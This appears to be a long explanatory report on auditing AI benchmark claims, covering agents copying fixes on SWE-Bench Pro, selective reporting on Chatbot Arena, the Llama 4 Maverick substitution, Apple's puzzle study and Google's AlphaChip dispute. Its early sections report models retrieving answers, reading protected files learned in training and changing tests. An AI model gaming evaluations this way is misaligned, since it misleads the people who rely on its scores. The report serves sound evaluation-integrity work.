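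Run logs can prove this kind of copying without a statistical argument, because they record the command that opened the fix, the text it returned and the model's nearly identical answer.

The most detailed audit comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how a second model read all 731 logs from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without knowing which attempts had passed. Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. In 63% of its successful attempts, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

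The model might have solved many of those tasks anyway, so less than 63% of the score may have been undeserved. To find out, Cursor removed the history and blocked almost all web access, then ran the test again.

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
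| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 point |

Opus 4.8 copied on 63% of its successful attempts, or about 400 tasks, but its score fell by the equivalent of only 103 tasks. So the model could apparently do about three-quarters of the copied tasks without copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar result for an unnamed leading model. That model had copied the official solution on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the testers blocked GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. The other 114 tasks account for nearly 16 points of its original score.

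Cursor promotes a competing benchmark built from private code, so it has an interest in this finding. However, its own model, Composer, had the biggest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cursor says it doesn't consider Composer's ordinary score on that benchmark reliable. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Jain notes that models tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. A sealed environment also blocks legitimate research, so models may have lost some points because they couldn't consult documentation, not because they couldn't look up the answers.

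Because some models copy much more than others, an open environment can distort comparisons between them. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 78.8% in the open environment. Its score fell to 57.3% after the researchers removed the history, hid answer files and blocked code-hosting sites. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell only from 50.0% to 49.1%, so GLM's lead shrank from 29 points to 8.

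A model can copy answers in this way even if its developer didn't train it on them, though training can encourage the copying. According to Vaughan, Z.AI had acknowledged that GLM-5.2 learned to read protected files during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Z.AI then added measures to suppress the behaviour. The model had learned a general habit of looking for answers, which it could use on a benchmark it had never seen.

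#### Deciding what counts as copying

A rule for reading logs has to separate copying from ordinary research. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* publishes its complete instructions for reviewing logs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes through a command line. A language model reads the log of every successful attempt, following the principle "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." It gives the attempt a score of zero if the model being tested obtained the reference solution, changed the tests or reproduced a required value that it never computed. Installing software and reading documentation are allowed, as is a failed search for the solution if the model then solves the task itself.

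Developers can run the same check on their own models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, describes an audit of 712 attempts on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, of which 500 had passed. A judge model flagged 24 of the 500, all on ten of the 89 tasks. In eight of the flagged attempts, the model had read the expected answer in a setup file, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. Counting all 24 as failures would lower the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. Because the developers disclosed these results, readers can make that correction, though the judge may have missed some cases or flagged others wrongly.

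Prevention is more reliable than detection, but partial measures leave gaps. CAIS cut off access to GitHub in its SWE-Bench Pro tests by blocking five addresses, and it warned that stronger models might find other routes. An agent could still reach a copy of the solution on another website. Cursor found an agent using such a page, which exposed both the fix and the hidden tests. Cursor's sealed environment blocks every site except an approved list of software sources. Epoch AI removes the later project history in its SWE-bench Verified runs and allows no network access.

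Neither measure stops a model from reproducing a fix it saw in training. To distinguish this from looking up the fix during the test, a checker should first seal the environment, then run a recall probe or use new tasks.

A benchmark's rules determine whether looking something up is a fault. FrontierMath allows models to search for mathematical papers because its problems are not public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but according to Epoch AI, it seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The model broke no rule, although the problem required less original mathematics than its author had intended.

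## Recomputing the results and looking for selective reporting

A checker starts a reanalysis by adding up the recorded marks and comparing the result with the published score. It takes more work to find out whether the conclusion depends on a decision the company could reasonably have made differently.

### Trying other reasonable choices

Suppose a company announces that its model A beats a rival, B, on 500 coding tasks, 400 in Python and 100 in Java. The records show that A solved 352 tasks (300 in Python and 52 in Java) and B solved 344 (284 and 60), so the published scores of 70.4% and 68.8% are correct. A alone solved 34 tasks and B alone solved 26, so the 1.6-point lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points and could easily be luck.

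The checker then repeats the comparison, changing one choice at a time.

| Choice | Model A | Rival | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's method | 70.4% | 68.8% | +1.6 |
| Leave out the 30 tasks on which either model crashed | 71.9% | 71.9% | 0 |
| Give the two languages equal weight | 63.5% | 65.5% | −2.0 |
| Allow two attempts at each task | 74.8% | 76.0% | −1.2 |
| Compare A with a different rival, C | 70.4% | 71.0% | −0.6 |

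Model A leads in one of the five analyses, so the results are too close to support the claim that it is ahead. They don't show that A is the worse model, nor do they show that the company was dishonest, since it used a normal method.

The five analyses draw on much the same tasks, so the count isn't a probability. A hostile critic can also cherry-pick analyses as easily as a company can. The checker should therefore list the alternatives before calculating anything, keep only those with a good reason behind them, and report every result. Two options for each of four choices make 16 combinations, which a computer can run in seconds.

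Some conclusions change much less than others when results are recomputed. The *Leaderboard Changelog* from Arena, the company that runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, records both kinds of result. In January 2026, Arena applied its filters for bad votes more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. In October, it revised a score for how well models use a command line. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, so a model that never failed earned no credit. The new one counts failures per command, and many models moved. Arena also changed how it detects failures at the same time, so the new definition may not explain all of the movement.

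### How picking the best score inflates it

Recomputing a score can't reveal that a company tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, because every published number would still be correct.

The size of this effect is fairly easy to work out. Suppose a company tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each score is the same true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one score lands less than x standard errors above the true value. Then

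chance that all 27 scores land below that point = Φ(x)²⁷

This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.975, which happens at x = 1.95. So half the time, the best of the 27 scores is at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average error is slightly larger, at 2.0 standard errors, because the best score is occasionally far too high. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the company will publish a score about 20 points too high on average.

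| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a limit of ten would still leave three-quarters of the effect.

For equally good versions, 20 points is a rough upper limit on the excess from choosing the highest score, because related versions tend to share their errors. If the people voting that month happen to ask questions that suit this family of models, all 27 scores rise together. Choosing the highest score adds nothing to that shared rise, because the choice benefits only from errors that differ between versions. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 20 points to 14, and 0.8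 would reduce it to 9.

### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A model rated 20 points above another should win 53% of the time, and one rated 100 points above should win 64%. When the models are of similar strength, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

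*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether companies were choosing their best scores in this way. The lead researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study out of frustration with how often the site showed a Cohere model. They combined about 2 million recorded votes with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

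The published data left out models that companies were testing privately under code names. To find them, the researchers ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked each unnamed model to identify itself. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and it had another 16 private models on the leaderboard for images.

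A model can be wrong about which company made it, but the count of 27 Meta models looks fairly solid. For 20 of them, at least eight separate answers named Meta or Llama, while four of the others rest on only one or two answers. Nobody outside Meta and the site's operators knows how the 27 scored or how many were candidates for the same release. The study therefore shows that Meta had the opportunity to pick a lucky score, but it doesn't show that Meta published one.

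#### What the study estimated

To measure the effect directly, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same small Cohere model twice. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models fell between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is noise. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the second version was probably better liked.

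The paper's simulations gave larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Private testing also gives a company more data, because each extra version receives more of the visitors' prompts. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. To test how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, the copies' win rate against a Meta model rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

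The last complaint was about models that had dropped out of the voting. The site officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while the mix of prompts was changing, altered the final ranking.

#### The operators' reply

The operators, who then used the name LMArena, disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

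| Finding | LMArena's reply | Which side the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received under 9% of the data | Open models account for 40.9% | Both, under different definitions. Adding models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences brings the study's own figure to 38.6% |
| Private testing can add about 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests | LMArena, on the 100 points |
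| Identical models received different ratings | The margins of error overlap | LMArena, though a company that picks the best score benefits from exactly this noise |
| A few companies receive special treatment | Any provider can test privately, and Cohere tested nine models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI | Unclear. The study found no private models from universities, but they may not have asked |
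| The policy on private tests was unstated | The rules have been public since March 2024 | Partly the study. LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in future that providers may test several versions |
| Arena data can improve results by 112% | That test used Arena-Hard, with no human votes | LMArena. The effect on the real leaderboard is unknown |

LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. This aim is reasonable, but the practice gives more data to the companies that already lead.

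The argument over private testing is mostly about two different kinds of gain. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, but their formula gives an upper limit. The average gain would be about 14 points, which is close to the 11 that LMArena found, so the two sides roughly agree about the effect of luck.

The larger estimates assume that the versions' true ratings differ. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of 50 versions will score about 47 points above the average version. Roughly 43 of those points are a real gain, because the company has found a version that voters prefer, and only about 4 are luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the simulation mixes real gains with luck and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

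This is a good answer to the charge that the published rating is false, but it doesn't make the competition fair. If two companies are equally skilled, one that enters a single version will usually get a rating near its average, while one that enters 50 gets its best. The chosen version may also be the one that best suits Arena voters rather than the one most useful elsewhere.

Readers can't allow for selective reporting unless they know how many versions a company tried. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply didn't address this. The operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, but the unpublished scores would show how selective the company had been.

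### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that Llama 4 Maverick offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz). Elo is an older name for this type of rating. Meta released a different version for public download.

Meta labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the announcement contained the words "experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but Meta gave no indication that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Readers would naturally have assumed that the score of 1417 was for the released model.

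In a public statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to tighten its rules and added the downloadable version to the site.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April. AiNews noted that several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rank can exaggerate the difference, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating. Testing a different version was still much more serious than a lucky score, which more votes would eventually correct, because votes for the experimental version could not show how the downloadable one would do.

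Meta told the press that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat. This confirmed the substitution, but Meta did not explain why it had put the score in an announcement about a different version.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, was blunter in an interview that Ars Technica published in January 2026. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His remark is useful evidence because he held a senior post at the company, and it fits what Meta had already admitted about the Arena. But in the quoted remark he doesn't identify the other benchmarks or say how much the scores changed.

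Reporting results from different versions of a model on different benchmarks can make a table misleading even if every entry is correct. Suppose one version scores 90 on chat and 60 on mathematics, while another scores 70 and 80. If the table shows 90 and 80, no single version achieved both scores. To guard against this, a checker should ask the company to confirm that one dated version produced every number, then rerun at least two of the tests on the version customers get.

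### The leaderboard's rules now

As of late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let a company test several versions of a model in private. Arena gives the company the results, removes the versions from the site and publishes nothing about any the company doesn't release. It has not adopted the study's main recommendation, to publish every score.

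LMArena has done more about lucky scores. Since September 2025, it has labeled models that companies tested anonymously and then released as "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes. It had originally promised this label only when a company tested more than ten versions, so the rule now covers more cases. But the original promise set a threshold of 2,000 new votes, while the current rules require only "enough".

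New votes remove the luck completely only if Arena also discards the old ones. Suppose the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions has 3,000 votes from private testing and a rating 13 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, a rating based on all 5,000 would still be about 8 points too high. Arena can separate votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated several ratings for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 using only votes from 1 July onwards. An outsider with dated votes could make the same calculation for any model and check whether ratings fall more after release for companies that test many versions.

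The rules also address what happened with Maverick. A company can now have a score listed up to two weeks before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. This should prevent another open substitution, but Arena can act only if it notices the difference.

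Arena has its own commercial interest in keeping companies happy. According to its *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. There is no evidence that this has affected a rating. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, but not the scores of withdrawn versions, so outsiders can't check for the kind of selection that would matter most.

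### When the claim goes beyond the test

A score can be accurate and free of selective reporting and still not support the claim a company bases on it. An Arena rating measures which answers visitors prefer. Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, reread 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It has an interest in promoting its own judges over unpaid volunteers, but a disagreement rate near one half suggests that its judges and the voters were looking for different things. The votes therefore don't establish that a company's top-rated model is the most accurate, even if the company says it is.

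This problem is common in academic benchmarks too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmarks support the claims people make from them. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword and found 2,189 matches. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

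Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the test measured that ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it can't show whether company-funded tests are better or worse. But since most academics also leave out the margin of error, its absence is weak evidence of bad faith.

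Bean and colleagues use AIME, the school mathematics competition, to show how a claim can go beyond the evidence. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions involve convenient numbers. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such questions, but it doesn't show that the model can handle large, awkward numbers.

xAI ran into the opposite problem when it launched Grok 4 in 2025. Its charts included higher scores on AIME and a similar contest, HMMT, for a version of the model that could run Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI paid for but did not control, objected that this changes what the contests test. One AIME problem asks how many sets of three whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. It is hard to do by hand and easy with a short program.

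Epoch AI called some of the charts misleading but found that this didn't undermine the overall conclusion. Grok 4 scored 88% overall in independent tests on 105 problems from three contests, compared with 85% for the previous best models. Epoch AI described this lead of about three problems as a small step forward.

xAI had also marked its own model's proofs for the USAMO, a much harder contest, and reported a score of 62%. Epoch AI pointed out that other companies did the same, but that readers can't compare such scores when each company may give partial credit differently. The details that xAI shared make it possible to estimate how much this matters. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and Grok 4 Heavy, the strongest version, reliably solved three of them, for 21 points out of 42. The rest of its score came from incomplete answers to two of the hardest problems, and Epoch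 AI found errors in both. A strict marker who gave those answers nothing would have lowered the score from 62% to 50%. Grok 4 Heavy would still have solved one more problem than any publicly available model had managed before it.

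## Deciding what has been shown: difference, error or misconduct

After re-running, auditing and recomputing a test, a checker still has to work out what the findings support. Someone who says the company's score is wrong could mean that a second run gave a lower number, that the answer key contained mistakes, or that someone lied. These are very different claims, so it helps to decide what evidence each one needs before the results come in.

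### A scale of verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Cannot be checked | A list of what is missing and who holds it |
| Reproduced | The same procedure gives the reported score, within the range that chance allows |
| Differs for a known reason | Changing one named thing, such as the scaffold, closes the gap |
| Differs without explanation | The gap is too large for chance, and the checker has ruled out the usual causes |
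| Error, but the conclusion stands | A specific fault that others can confirm, and a corrected result that still supports the claim |
| Error that changes the conclusion | A specific fault that others can confirm, and a corrected result that no longer supports the claim |
| Deliberate misreporting | A false or misleading result, and separate evidence that someone knew |

A verdict applies to one claim, not to a whole paper or company. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 71% and beat a rival by 3 points. Auditors find a grading mistake, and the corrected scores are 69% for the model and 67% for the rival. The reported score was wrong, but the model still leads. If the corrected scores were instead 67% for the model and 69% for the rival, the company's main claim, that its model beat the rival, would also be wrong.

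One claim can also receive two verdicts. If the answer key contains mistakes, a score can be both reproduced and wrong. Other cases don't fit clearly into one row. The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 has several likely causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found many faulty tasks, but readers can't tell from the count how much a given model's score should change.

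If the evidence could support either of two verdicts, the checker should publish the milder one and explain what is missing.

### What it takes to show intent

A wrong number and a motive don't show that anyone acted deliberately. Every developer profits from a high score, so honest and dishonest companies have the same motive, and both make mistakes. US policy on misconduct in federally funded research excludes honest error and requires evidence that someone more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The policy wouldn't normally cover a company's launch announcement, but its standard is sensible for anyone considering an accusation of misconduct.

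The best evidence is a document from before publication. If an employee wrote in an internal message that the correct grader gave 64% and asked staff to use the other one, the company knew it was using the wrong grader. An admission is also strong evidence, but only of what it covers. Meta confirmed that it had entered a custom version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard, which established that it had substituted the model but not that it intended to deceive.

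A pattern of choices is weaker evidence, and critics can easily misread it. Engineers know their own model best and may honestly pick settings that suit it, and one decision, such as using an in-house scaffold, can determine several others. Suppose a company made eight arbitrary choices about a test, each between two reasonable options, and all eight favoured its own model. This would happen once in 256 times if each choice were a coin toss, but honest choices could produce it more often.

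Critics can also be selective. If a critic examines 20 choices and lists only the eight that favoured the company, those eight are not unusual, because chance alone would produce about ten. A pattern of favourable choices is more persuasive if the critic lists every choice, including those that hurt the company, and more persuasive still if dated records show that the company changed its method after seeing a disappointing result.

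### Apple's puzzles and *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fail almost completely on puzzles above a certain size. Researchers at Apple tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. They took 25 answers from each model at each size and had a program check every move.

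One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that size they also started to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

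#### The impossible crossings

In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, so every model was bound to score zero on those puzzles.

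Anyone can confirm this without access to a model. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so the limit with three seats is five pairs. A short program can also check this by brute force. Six pairs are 12 people, each on one of two banks, and the boat is on one bank or the other, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. The program can follow every legal crossing from the start and confirm that no sequence of them gets everyone across.

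The largest Hanoi puzzles were impossible for a different reason. Lawsen estimated that writing down one move takes about ten tokens. A puzzle with thirteen disks takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, but the Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000.

#### Mistakes in the rebuttal

Lawsen's comment had faults too. The first version assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at each step. They would then run out of tokens at six or seven disks, close to where they failed, and the token limit would explain nearly all the failures. But readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models went straight to the final list. In that case the limit allows about 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen corrected the calculation, along with a formula that used ten tokens per move where the text said five.

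The revised comment argues that models chose to stop early, and quotes one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some answers probably did end that way. Shojaee and colleagues replied that on the eight-disk puzzle, the first failure typically came around the 40th of 255 moves, far from any limit. Researchers could use the logs to count how many of those answers contained an illegal move and how many just broke off.

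Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Success also doesn't show that a model can work through the 32,767 moves itself, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the model could have memorized.

#### What remained of the claim

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that their findings stood because models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs up, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. They said they dropped the larger crossings because these need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. It would have been better to say plainly that the old versions had no solution.

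Later researchers tested only solvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that models still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight disks, but could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so the token limit was not the main reason for the failures.

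Because the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, the original results can't show that models fail at the task as the number of pairs grows. The failures on three pairs still count, as do the failures on Tower of Hanoi at seven to nine disks.

The meaning of the Hanoi failures is less clear. If a model has the same chance p of getting each move right, its chance of writing M moves without an error is pᴹ. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to one error in about 150 moves. At that rate it would solve five disks 81% of the time, seven disks 43%, nine disks 3% and ten disks 0.1%. On a chart this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

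Shojaee and colleagues found that R1 still failed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its output. That doesn't rule out a constant rate of slips. Without randomness, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 25 answers provide little more evidence than one. But a constant rate of slips can't explain why models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles.

The paper is good evidence that several models from early 2025 couldn't reliably write long lists of moves, but the same results could come from an error rate that better training would lower, so they are poor evidence of a fundamental barrier. Nothing in the dispute suggests deliberate misreporting. Critics could find the mistake because the researchers had disclosed the size of the boat.

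### Google's chip-placement paper

The Apple dispute was fairly easy to settle because anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution. A dispute over Google's chip-design method has lasted more than five years, largely because Google tested the method mainly on its own unreleased chips.

The method handles macro placement, the step where engineers position a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. A good layout keeps the wires short and ensures that signals arrive on time. In *Nature* in June 2021, Google researchers reported that in under six hours their system produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human experts. The system used reinforcement learning, placing blocks one at a time and learning from a score for the finished layout. Google later named it AlphaChip.

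Google released code in January 2022, but not everything needed to repeat the study. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt missing parts and ran the method on designs that others could obtain. They compared its layouts with those produced by humans, commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique that tries many random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. At a conference that March, Kahng concluded that Google's technology did not perform as its authors had claimed, according to Communications of the ACM.

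Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the San Diego group had not run the method described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues then redid the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed study whose current version dates from late 2025.

| Google's objection to the 2023 study | What the updated study did |
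|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024 |
| 26 data-collection processes instead of 512 | Used 256 and allowed more time |
| 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Kept 8, with the same batch size as Google |
| Training stopped too early | Allowed 400 rounds, twice the number that Google suggested |
| Old chip technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including one from Google |

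#### Was the replication faithful?

The most serious objection was that pre-training had been left out. AlphaChip is supposed to train on other chips before it works on a new one. Goldie and colleagues compared the omission to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it had trained on any games. In their *Nature* paper, the system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results that the pre-trained one reached in six.

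Cheng and colleagues answered that the released code had come without scripts for pre-training. They also quoted notes from 2022 in which Google reported that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training just means running the method on several examples.

Google was right that the 2023 study left out a central part of the published method. But Google had not released the 20 chip blocks it had used to train the system, so outsiders couldn't have repeated that step exactly.

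Arguments like this can't be settled if the only proof that a replication was faithful is that it got the original result, because then no replication could count against the original. Replicators can avoid this problem by first reproducing a result that both sides accept. Google had published a cost of 0.787 (lower is better) for its public test design, Ariane. Cheng and colleagues got 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it, so they were evidently running the software properly.

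They could also restore the missing step and check whether their conclusion changed. The table gives the estimated total wire length, in metres, for Ariane and two enlarged copies of it.

| Design | AlphaChip, no pre-training | AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 blocks) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Doubled (266 blocks) | 2.91 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Quadrupled (532 blocks) | Training failed | 3.89 | 3.42 |

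Google was right that pre-training matters. It cut the wire length by 36% on the doubled design, although the pre-trained system also trained for twice as many rounds on that design. On the largest design, the method didn't work without pre-training. But annealing's layouts still used 12% to 14% less wire than the pre-trained system's on all three designs. Leaving out pre-training had made AlphaChip look worse than it was, but it didn't cause the overall result.

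The main comparison covered three other designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing gave shorter final wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, and the commercial software gave the shortest wires of any method in eight. Google had objected that this software was newer than its paper, so Cheng and colleagues tried three versions of the software, the oldest from 2019, on one design and found similar results.

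The timing results were more mixed. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations than annealing in six of the nine cases, but their own figures show five. This small error favours Google and doesn't affect the paper's conclusion. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing.

#### What outsiders still can't check

None of this shows that the numbers in *Nature* were false. They came mostly from Google's own chips, where AlphaChip might do better. Goldie and colleagues describe a test from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 blocks of Google's chips without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Luck is unlikely to explain these results. But Google's licences prevent it from publishing comparisons with those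 tools, and outsiders can't inspect the layouts.

Google has also used AlphaChip in several generations of its chips. Its engineers evidently found the layouts good enough to manufacture, but that doesn't show other methods would have done worse.

#### The accusations of misconduct

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made more serious charges in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He wrote that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it, and he also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and say that Markov offered no evidence for the last two charges.

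Goldie and colleagues also criticise Markov's disclosures. Markov had a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing design tools. They say he had also co-written one of the two studies his article relies on, and that the article didn't disclose this. The magazine that published the article has since added a notice saying it is investigating the article's disclosures. Readers can't count a study Markov co-wrote as independent support for his technical criticisms, though an undisclosed tie doesn't make those criticisms wrong.

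A Google employee had raised concerns within the company about possible fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a court declaration in which a Google investigator reports that the employee suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it. The employee later sued Google over his dismissal. In 2023 a judge, without ruling on the research, let the case proceed because the employee had plausibly alleged retaliation.

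*Nature* began an investigation in September 2023 and put a note on the paper. Kahng, who had written a favourable commentary for the same issue in 2021, retracted it because he had learned more about Google's methods. A year later, *Nature* removed its note and published an addendum with further details of the method. Goldie and colleagues quote a message from an editor who had found "little that actually needs correcting". The outcome counts against the accusation of misconduct, but it isn't a replication, because editors can clear a paper without anyone repeating the work.

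Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025, and none seems to have appeared since. Goldie and colleagues point to a 2021 follow-up paper that included a public benchmark from a 2015 chip-design contest. Madden (2026), a researcher at Binghamton University, writes that independent experts check every result in the yearly contests that produce such benchmarks. He had earlier told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the benchmarks itself and astonish everybody.

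The results on Google's own chips can't be checked. The broader claim that AlphaChip beats older methods has failed on the public designs the San Diego group tried, and the objection about pre-training no longer explains that failure. No public evidence justifies a verdict of deliberate misreporting.

### Publishing the verdict

#### Giving the company a right of reply

Goldie and colleagues complain that nobody contacted them before the 2023 study came out, and say they would gladly have helped correct it. The San Diego group had been talking to other Google engineers since April 2022. But Goldie and colleagues say that those engineers had warned the group that the study used far too little computing, and that the group published without fixing this.

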